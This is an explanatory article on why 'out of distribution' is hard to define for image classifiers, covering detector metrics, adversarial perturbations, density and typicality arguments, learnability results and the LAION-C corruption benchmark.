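# Why it is unclear when an image counts as out of distribution

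## Image classifiers, distribution shift and three kinds of out-of-distribution image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its developers train it on example pictures, and its labels are most reliable on pictures that resemble those examples. In use, it also receives pictures that don't resemble them, and a person or a second program has to decide whether to trust the label. Researchers call these unfamiliar pictures out of distribution (OOD) and the familiar ones in-distribution (ID), but they draw the boundary between the two in different places.

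A survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier. The classifier has only food labels, so it will label the face as some dish unless another check stops it. In a self-driving car, the same kind of check should warn the driver and hand over control. As the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains, safety claims about a system hold only within a defined range of operating conditions, and OOD detection is meant to identify when the system has left that range. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, use the term runtime monitor for a component that rejects unsafe predictions before they do damage. They argue that sorting images into ID and OOD is a poor way to build one.

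### What a classifier learns, and from what

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that appears in much of this research, has ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A neural network for CIFAR-10 turns the pixel values of an image into ten numbers, one per class, which researchers call logits. A function named softmax then converts the logits z₁, …, z₁₀ into positive shares that add up to one:

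pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The network labels an image with the class that receives the largest share. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that the correct class of each training image receives a larger share.

This procedure doesn't train the network to recognize images that belong to none of the ten classes. The shares add up to one for any input, and the exponential function magnifies small differences between the logits. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives the leading class 95%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top digit received 91% on average. A high share is therefore weak evidence that the image shows a digit.

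The training distribution is the source of the training examples, modelled as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. Statisticians imagine an endless supply of labelled images, some common and others rare, and treat the training set as a random sample from it. The usual argument for trusting a classifier assumes that future images will be drawn independently from the same distribution.

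Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs. Researchers have only the sample, so they use the test set as their examples of in-distribution (ID) images. These are images that the makers of the dataset collected and labelled along with the training images but kept out of training. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated all test images as ID, and later work followed them. According to Guérin and colleagues, researchers use this convention because there is no clear rule for whether a given image came from the training distribution. The convention is sensible, since the test images share their origin with the training images and the network has not memorised them. But it covers only those 10,000 images and cannot be used to decide whether a new photograph from somebody's phone is ID.

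### Detectors and how researchers measure them

A detector is a program that gives each image x a score s(x) and compares it with a fixed score threshold δ. If s(x) is above δ, the detector accepts the image as ID; otherwise it rejects it as OOD. (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) and some other works reverse the scale, so that high scores mean OOD.) The simplest score is the largest softmax share, called the maximum softmax probability. Other detectors score an image by how close its features, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits, are to those of the training images.

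Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. One ID image scores 0.45, one scores 0.65 and the other 18 score above 0.80. The OOD images score 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75. Which images the detector flags as OOD depends on the score threshold its operator sets.

| Score threshold | ID images accepted (true positive rate) | OOD images accepted (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
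| 0.64 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.78 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The true positive rate is the fraction of ID images that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the fraction of OOD images that it accepts by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors, researchers often fix the true positive rate at 95% and report the resulting false positive rate, called FPR95, where lower is better. In the example, FPR95 is 20%.

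AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. Here there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of ID and OOD images. The 18 high-scoring ID images score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 90 pairs. The ID image at 0.65 scores higher than four OOD images and the one at 0.45 scores higher than two, which brings the total to 96 pairs and gives an AUROC of 0.96. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

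Neither measure depends on how common OOD images are, which matters a good deal in use. If 100 images in 100,000 were OOD, the example detector at threshold 0.64 would reject 80 of them, along with 4,995 ordinary images. Only about one in 63 rejected images would be OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted this limitation of AUROC for groups of very different size and also reported a measure based on precision and recall. Papers also differ in which group they call "positive", which matters when comparing their results. Guérin and colleagues use the word for the images that a monitor rejects, the opposite of the usage above.

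### Where the detection task came from

Statisticians had long looked for outliers and anomalies, but the task in its present form dates from Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. They posed two related problems, predicting whether a classifier will get a given test image wrong and predicting whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data. They tried the maximum softmax probability on both. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, this score separated correctly from incorrectly labelled test images with an AUROC of 93%, and test images from scene photographs in another dataset with an AUROC of 95%. Because one score did well at both tasks, it was easy to think of them as nearly the same task.

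Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, addressed only the second problem. Their detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax step and shifts each image very slightly in the direction that raises its score. The shift tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which makes the two groups easier to separate. For one CIFAR-10 network tested against crops from Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, which is impossible when the OOD images are unforeseen, though they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

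Many more detectors followed, and the problem is still open. Valdenegro-Toro trained a digit classifier and tested it on pictures of clothing, which is about as easy a case as possible. The AUROC was 0.97, yet the network gave very high confidence to its labels for some of the clothes and low confidence to its labels for some misshapen digits.

### New classes, changed appearance and adversarial images

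The early experiments took their OOD images mostly from other datasets or from random noise. Researchers have since applied the label to three kinds of image that don't have much in common.

Semantic shift is the appearance of classes for which the classifier has no label, such as a frog shown to a program that knows only "cat" and "dog". Any label the program gives is wrong, so the only good outcome is for it to reject the image. New classes can still be hard to detect, because a network learns only features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. Because the network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, their features overlapped heavily. A standard feature-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537,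 hardly better than guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that such detectors measure whether an image has unusual features or an uncertain label, and that neither means the image comes from another distribution.

In covariate shift, the look of the images changes in a way that should leave their classes unchanged. For example, a network trained on photographs of dogs may receive a pencil drawing of a dog, or one trained on sunny road scenes may receive a road scene in heavy rain. The image still has a correct class, and the classifier may well predict it. Much of the research on covariate shift uses corruptions, which are alterations such as noise, blur or brightening that are not designed to fool a particular classifier. A corruption's strength is how heavily it is applied to an image. This is easy to confuse with the detector's score threshold when a paper refers only to "the threshold".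 In the notation of Yang and colleagues, covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of images, while semantic shift changes both P(X) and P(Y), the distribution of labels. Valdenegro-Toro's definition of covariate shift allows new classes, whereas Li and colleagues require the label to stay the same.

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes in order to make a classifier err, usually within a size limit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that hardly perceptible changes could do this. The best-known picture, which OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces, starts from a panda. After the attacker adds a faint pattern the classifier labels the image a gibbon with high confidence, and a person still sees the same panda. It comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014),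 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who computed the altered image x′ from the original x in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the error that training is meant to reduce, and its gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to move each pixel value to increase that error. The attacker moves every value in its own direction by the same small amount, ε. In general ε, the perturbation bound, is the largest change the attacker may make, and here it applies to each pixel value separately. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

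Such small changes are enough because they add up across many pixels. If a network were simply a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, changing each pixel by at most ε could shift the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same explanation to apply. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a related result for convolutional networks, the type most common in image work. They considered two-class networks with random weights and showed that, under conditions on the depth, layer widths and activation function, one gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. The change needed is typically of the order of the image's length (as a vector of pixel values)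 divided by the square root of the number of values. For a CIFAR-sized image with 3,072 values, that is about 1/55 of the image's length, up to a constant factor. The theorem is about untrained networks, so it does not by itself explain the panda example.

All of these definitions depend on an image's true class, which someone has to decide when the image has been altered. Theorists use a label oracle, an idealised judge that gives the true class of any image or says that it has none. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it as a function 𝒪 that maps every possible image either to one of the classes 1, …, C or to a "garbage class" ⊥. In their experiments a group of people stood in for the oracle, and an altered digit counted as having changed class only if more than 70% of them agreed on the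 same new label. Their oracle has only the classifier's own classes, so an oracle for digits would assign a clear photograph of a frog to the garbage class. Guérin and colleagues allow their oracle more classes, and for them an image shows a new class when the oracle's answer is not among the classifier's labels. The frog then belongs to a new class, and only an image with nothing recognisable in it, such as a grey smear, is unlabelable, meaning that the oracle assigns it no class.

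New classes are the easier case, since comparing two lists of labels usually settles whether an image is OOD. Altered images are harder. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs step by step and ran into three questions. The first is how strong a corruption must be before the image counts as OOD, since brightness and blur increase by degrees. The second is whether an altered image counts as OOD if it is still within the classifier's model scope, the set of images it labels correctly. The third is whether a heavily altered photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, because if it is not, the classifier had no correct label to give.

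## What it means for one image to come from the training distribution

Suppose somebody photographs a dog with a phone and shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The picture belongs to no test set, so we can only judge whether it is ID from the picture itself. For a single picture, "from the same distribution" could have at least four precise meanings, and they give different answers even for ordinary photographs.

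A 32 × 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. It is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the CIFAR-10 training set is 50,000 such points.

### Support

On one reading, an image is in distribution (ID) if it lies in the support of the training distribution, which is the set of all images the distribution gives a probability above zero, however small.

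Almost every image is in the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of images with nonzero probability. Camera sensors add random noise to each pixel value, and the usual model of that noise is a Gaussian (bell curve), which gives every value some probability. Suppose a photo of a dog and a photo of a house number differ by 50 brightness levels at each of their 3,072 pixel values, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 levels. A camera pointed at the dog is then about 10^66,700 times less likely to record the house number than a noise-free picture of the dog. The probability is still above zero, so the photo of the house number is in the support.

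Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, makes their supports overlap everywhere, although one would expect the two to have nothing in common. Real noise may have limits, which would make the support smaller, but nobody knows where the support would end, and we can't determine that from 50,000 training examples. Defining the support as only the training images would be precise, but it would make every test image OOD.

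### The convex hull of the training images

A stricter reading looks at the region that the training images enclose. Their convex hull is the set of all weighted averages

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

where x₁, …, x_N are the training images and the weights are zero or positive and add up to one. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle between them. Many researchers call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation, and expect a model to do worse at the second.

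*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argued that new images practically never fall inside the convex hull of the training images. An image is outside the hull if, for example, its top left corner is darker than in every training image, or its left half is brighter than its right half by a larger margin than in any of them. A space of 3,072 dimensions allows a great many such measurements, and an image is outside the hull if it exceeds all the training images on just one.

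*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, a 2020 paper that defines extrapolation in the same way, gives the geometric reason that the volume of high-dimensional shapes lies mostly near their boundary. In a disc, the outermost 1% of the radius holds about 2% of the area. In a ball of 3,072 dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius holds all but about four parts in 10^14 of the volume. New points therefore land near the surface, which the hull of the old points rarely reaches.

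Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the dimension d grows, the chance that a new point falls in the convex hull of N earlier ones goes to zero if N stays below 2^(d/2)/d. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and a 459-digit number for 3,072. The theorem describes a limit, so these figures are only a guide, but 50,000 images fall far short of both.

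Balestriero and colleagues also checked real datasets, because photographs are not spread evenly through a ball. They kept only the central patch of each image, or shrank the image, and increased the number of pixel values step by step. For handwritten digits, CIFAR and ImageNet (a much larger collection of labelled photographs), the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially and became negligible long before the images reached full size. The share also fell quickly when they used a network's features instead of pixels. With 10 randomly chosen features out of 512 from a pretrained network, 92% of CIFAR test images were inside the hull. With 20 features, 21% were inside, and with 30, none were.

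If ID meant "inside the hull", nearly all of the CIFAR-10 test set would be OOD, even though it is the standard example of ID images. The hull also contains images that should count as OOD, such as the average of all 50,000 training images, which is a brownish smudge. Fading a test photograph towards this average will eventually bring it into the hull, perhaps when the object is no longer visible.

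Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull had been computed in the wrong space. Two artificial neurons might respond to one quantity, such as the angle of a line, each most strongly at its own preferred angle. As the angle changes, their pair of responses traces a curve. An angle halfway between two training angles is clearly an interpolation, but its pair of responses lies on the curve, not on the straight segment between the two training points.

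To undo this bending, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 values in a classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10. In this smaller space, the vast majority of test images lay in the hull. More accurate classifiers needed fewer dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a cube with eight or more dimensions in two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but the drawings made the corners look enclosed. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is better justified than a drawing because the classifier still works on the restored values. But it preserves only what the classifier needs for its own classes. In the network that Li, Lu and colleagues had not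 trained to tell dogs from cats, a hull in feature space would probably have enclosed many of the dogs.

The feature-space result is also less settled than either side suggests. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features, but that the test images lie a limited distance outside the hull. How far outside the hull an image lies may matter more than whether it is outside. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training images predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, which makes sense because a point can be inside the hull and still be far from every training image. But closeness is a matter of degree, so it remains unclear how close an image must be to count as in distribution.

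### Density

A probability density p(x) gives the probability per unit of volume around a point x. It therefore seems to offer a graded answer to whether an image comes from the training distribution, whereas the support gives only yes or no. The usual rule is to set a density threshold that, say, 95% of the distribution lies above, and to reject images below it.

The ranking depends on how the images are stored. Suppose an image is just one brightness value x between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and bright images are more common, with density p(x) = 2x. Now store a different number z = f(x) instead, where f is reversible. The change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

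p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. Squaring the brightness gives f′(x) = 2x, and cubing it gives f′(x) = 3x².

| Image | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark (x = 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 | 6.67 |
| Bright (x = 0.9) | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

In the original file, the bright image has nine times the probability density of the dark one. In the squared file their densities are equal, and in the cubed file the dark image has nine times the density of the bright one. All three files contain the same pictures, and a program can convert any of them into the others without loss. Cameras and image formats apply similar power curves when they store brightness.

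For full images, the derivative becomes the Jacobian determinant |det ∂f/∂x|, the factor by which f stretches volume near x. Le Lan and Dinh used the formula to prove two general results. First, for a density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, one can choose almost any set of scores in advance and find a reversible encoding that makes the densities equal those scores by altering a single coordinate. Second, for any two points in a space of two or more dimensions, there is an encoding that swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, even if one point is an ordinary image and the other is an outlier.

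Le Lan and Dinh concede that nobody stores photographs in an encoding built to confuse a detector. But they argue that the standard encodings are accidental too, since manufacturers tuned film and sensors for particular purposes and dataset makers shrank images in arbitrary ways. They also built an example in ordinary pixel colours. Most of its pixels were shades of near-black, about one in a thousand was white, and one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. The density rule rejected only the dark grey pixels, although a viewer would pick out the white ones as odd. The near-black pixels were spread over a thousand times more colour volume than the white ones, so they were no denser.

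These arguments assume that the density is known exactly. In practice, a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those it has seen, has to estimate it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it gave to other images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, and SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density around 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

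The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and several other pairs of datasets. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher densities to house numbers. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers didn't give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images. For a restricted kind of Glow model, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap largely by pixel variance, which is lower in house-number images and puts them nearer the dense centre of the distribution.

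Researchers disagree about whether the density rule fails because of bad estimates or because the rule itself is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh hold that it would fail even with perfect estimates. They report that Zhang and colleagues, who assume that ID and OOD images never overlap, blame the estimates. The experiments can't settle this because the true density of photographs is unknown. Li, Lu and colleagues have evidence that better estimates alone would not be enough to fix the rule. When they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of ImageNet images and then deliberately made the fit worse, detection steadily improved.

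### Typicality

The densest point of a distribution can be one that it practically never produces. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions draws each coordinate independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is

p(x) = (2π)^(−1536) · exp(−‖x‖²/2)

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin itself. But the squared distance is a sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so it comes out close to 3,072 every time. The distance is about √3,072 ≈ 55.4, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. At the origin the density is about 10^667 times higher than at a typical sample. The region near the origin is so small, compared with the shell at distance 55, that no sample lands there.

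In picture terms, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, describe a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density of all, yet every sample is a field of noise. They proposed to accept images whose density is close to the usual value, and to reject those whose density is too high as well as too low. For a batch of M images x₁, …, x_M, their test computes

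| (1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. If the result is larger than a score threshold, which they set using held-out ID images, the test rejects the whole batch.

Nalisnick and colleagues report their main results for batches of 2, 10 and 25 images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It did worse on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs from a hundred classes, rejecting only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the test could not tell CIFAR images from faces because their densities matched so closely.

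Batches help because averaging removes the luck of the individual draw, but a classifier judging one photograph has no batch to average over. A bizarre image can also look normal on a single measure such as density. In the Gaussian example, the point with first coordinate 55.4 and all others zero has the density expected of a sample, so it passes, although no sample will ever have a coordinate near 55. A check on the largest coordinate would catch it, but other strange points would pass that check. Li, Lu and colleagues note that different notions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary. Typicality also depends on the encoding, as density does. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a reversible encoding can spread a distribution evenly over a cube, which gives every image the same density and makes them all equally typical.

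### Why one image cannot settle the question

An image file can carry identical pixels whether it came from CIFAR-10 or from another collection. Where it came from is a fact about its history, and the pixels are at best evidence of it. How strong that evidence is depends on what the other source might have been. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is OOD are

[π / (1 − π)] × [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)]

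where π is the share of OOD images in use. All the readings above use only the denominator, p(x | ID).

Changing the numerator can change whether an image counts as OOD, even when the image and the training distribution stay the same. Suppose that ID images have a single feature that follows a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, and that a new image has the value 1. If OOD images follow the same curve around 2, the new image is equally likely under both distributions. If they follow it around −2, the image is about 55 times as likely under the ID distribution as under the OOD one.

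Li, Lu and colleagues use the case where the OOD curve lies around 2 to show why a better density model can be a worse detector. A perfect model of the ID images ranks values by their distance from 0, so it scores −3 as strongly OOD, even though the OOD source almost never produces −3. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly centres the ID images far to the left ranks lower values as more ID, which is the correct order for this OOD source, and its AUROC is 0.92. Unlike either density alone, the ratio of the two densities also stays the same when the encoding changes, because the change multiplies both by the same factor.

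Using the ratio requires guessing how OOD images are distributed. Researchers' guesses have included noisy versions of the training images and the distribution implied by a file compressor. Le Lan and Dinh, citing Zhang and colleagues, report that no test can beat random chance against an unspecified alternative. This is because a detector that rejects 5% of ID images accepts the other 95%, and some possible source produces only images of the kind it accepts.

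A branch of learning theory studies how much one has to assume to detect OOD images. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider algorithms that see only ID images in training. They call OOD detection learnable for a given collection of pairs of ID and OOD distributions if there is a single algorithm whose expected loss, for every pair, approaches the lowest that its class of detectors allows as the training set grows.

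If the collection contains all pairs of training and OOD sources, including those that overlap, detection is not learnable. The training images don't depend on the OOD source, so the algorithm has to return the same detector whatever that source is. But when the two sources overlap, the best detector depends on how much of the OOD source falls in the shared region.

Fang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, OOD detection can't be learned even when the two sources never produce the same image. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. Ordinary image files meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, so the theorem is little help to someone with 50,000 images. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector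 to work in every case, but they are more hopeful about OOD images whose classes and style both differ clearly from those of the training images.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of training images needed may depend on the unknown distributions. They showed that OOD detection is still not learnable in general, even when the in-distribution and OOD distributions don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, some of which place OOD images in the gaps between the training images.

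Several further assumptions make detection learnable. One is that every ID image is at least some known distance from every OOD image. A simple detector then works by accepting any image within that distance of a training image and rejecting the rest. Another is that one of the two densities is smooth, so it can't jump abruptly between neighbouring images. A third is that the ID region is convex and the ID density is continuous. A detector can then safely accept the hull of the training images, so the hull reading is right for such data. Photographs don't meet the convexity condition, because the average of two photographs is a double exposure.

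Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark datasets happen to have convenient properties. One such property, distance between the sources, is plausible for photographs of dogs and house numbers, but not for a single photograph that somebody gradually brightens. Wherever one draws the line between ID and OOD brightness, some images on either side of it will be almost identical.

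### Which training data is meant

All four readings also require us to know what the training data is. We do for CIFAR-10, which is a closed list of files, but many current vision models learn from billions of images collected from the web, and nobody has looked through them all.

ImageNet-C, a standard OOD benchmark, consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at five levels of severity. These images were new to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a web-scale image collection, for the names of these corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. They also cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that test sets defined by style, such as sketches or paintings, overlap with a 400-million-image version of LAION. So a blurred photograph of a dog can be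 OOD for a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs but ID for one trained on LAION, which undermines ImageNet-C as an OOD benchmark for the second network. Some networks are trained on LAION first and ImageNet afterwards, and for these it isn't obvious which dataset counts as the training distribution.

Li, Klein and colleagues therefore made a new benchmark, LAION-C, with six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

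- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a patch of another photograph that has a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and the like.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
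- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five levels, which they tuned so that at the highest level either people or a mid-sized model could only guess. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied every distortion at every level to 273 photographs from each broad class, producing about 131,000 images.

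They offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is "more OOD" than ImageNet-C for models trained on LAION. One is the search just described, which shows that the old corruptions exist in the web data but not how common they are. Another is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarises the features of each image collection by their mean and covariance and calculates how far apart two summaries are. The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't provide a threshold above which a collection is OOD. FID also compares whole collections, so it cannot show whether a single image is OOD. Part of both distances may come from the subjects of the photographs, since ImageNet differs from LAION even without the distortions.

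Li, Klein and colleagues' remaining evidence is that the same models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. They reason that if models solve a test set almost perfectly, either the models generalize very well or the test set isn't strictly OOD, and that a much harder set is likely to be more OOD.

The study tested 58 vision models on the full benchmark, and the chatbot models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48,000 of its images. Nineteen people also completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, a person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The best model averaged 67.5% across the benchmark, against 55.2% for the best human results and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both date from 2024 and are well behind current models.

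To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, the team took one large model pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the five levels.

| Distortion | Best person | Best model | Large model before fine-tuning | Large model after fine-tuning |
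|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and are far ahead on the others. A few years earlier, people were far ahead on distorted images. But the models don't seem to recognize images the way people do. Agreement between the errors of models and people was at most about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means erring on exactly the same images. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models sometimes use the visible background when the object is almost entirely covered.

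These results suggest that difficulty is a poor proxy for being OOD. Luminance Checkerboard is as artificial as the other five distortions, but one model still labels 98.6% of its images correctly, so it would hardly count as OOD if difficulty were the test. Stickers, at the highest level, hides about 92% of the object. Such an image would be hard even for a model trained on millions like it, and whether it still has a correct label is a separate problem.

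The fine-tuning experiment offers a better measure, because it separates unfamiliarity from lost information. If a model gains accuracy from fine-tuning on a distortion, it had lacked that accuracy because the distortion was new. By that measure, Vertical Lines, with a gain of 42 points, was much less familiar to the model than Luminance Checkerboard, with a gain of 10. The measure is imperfect, since fine-tuning may also teach a model to exploit background cues or flaws in the distortion program. The gains for Stickers and Geometric Shapes are also uncertain. The paper breaks accuracy down by level as well, and those figures average to 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after it for Stickers, and to 12% and 90% for Geometric Shapes.

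LAION-C may not stay unfamiliar for long. Glitch art and photographic mosaics were on the web before it, and its Glitched distortion is modelled on a public program for making glitch art. The benchmark is now online too. Li, Klein and colleagues ask others not to train on it, but programs that collect web images in bulk may still pick it up, which would put its distortions in training data.

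## Whether corrupted images are counted as in or out

Suppose we know that a classifier's training data contains no heavily blurred photographs, and the classifier receives a heavily blurred photograph of a dog. Researchers disagree about whether that image is in or out of distribution. Some leave such images out of their tests, some want the detector to reject them, and others want the detector to accept them and the classifier to label them correctly.

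### Covariate and semantic shift as formulas

Let P_tr be the distribution of the training data and P_te the distribution in use. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define covariate shift by two conditions:

P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x) and P_tr(y | x) = P_te(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that image x has the label y. Different images turn up, or turn up more often, but each image keeps its label. For semantic shift they compare the set of training classes, 𝒴_tr, with the set of test classes, 𝒴_te, and require that the two have no member in common:

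𝒴_tr ∩ 𝒴_te = ∅

*OODBench* (2026) uses the same two definitions for models that handle both images and text. Comparing sets of classes is stricter than checking whether P(Y) has changed. If the training images are half cats and half dogs, but the test images are 10% cats and 90% dogs, then P(Y) has changed although no new class has appeared.

The covariate condition requires P_te(y | x) to equal P_tr(y | x), but if the training source never produces heavily blurred photographs, P_tr(y | x) is undefined for them. Their labels have to come from outside the training distribution, and makers of corruption benchmarks copy each label from the original photograph.

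Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report finding no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, and they propose one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark suite. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its labelled images fall in a region to which the training distribution assigns zero probability. Pictures of cars are OOD for an animal classifier because the label "car" never occurs in its training data. But images with a corruption that the training distribution never produces would also meet the definition, whatever their labels. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count a blurry picture of a dog as ID because "dog" is a known class.

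### Leave out, reject or accept

The standard OpenOOD test includes no corrupted images. Its ID images are clean, and its OOD images all come from datasets with other classes. Yang and colleagues explain in their survey that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test generalization, meaning whether a classifier still finds the right label. They reserve detection for new classes. This division is reasonable, but it leaves open how a deployed detector will treat a blurred photo of a dog.

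Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) wanted the detector in *Generalized ODIN* to reject both images with a changed appearance and images of unseen classes. They argue that either can cause catastrophic failures, often without any error message. They trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 classes in several styles, and treated everything else as OOD. The table gives AUROC in percent.

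| OOD images | Classes | Maximum softmax probability | Hsu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | New | 75.1 | 69.8 |
| Sketches | Known | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches | New | 81.8 | 89.1 |
| Quick doodles | Known | 78.8 | 96.9 |
| Quick doodles | New | 80.5 | 97.4 |

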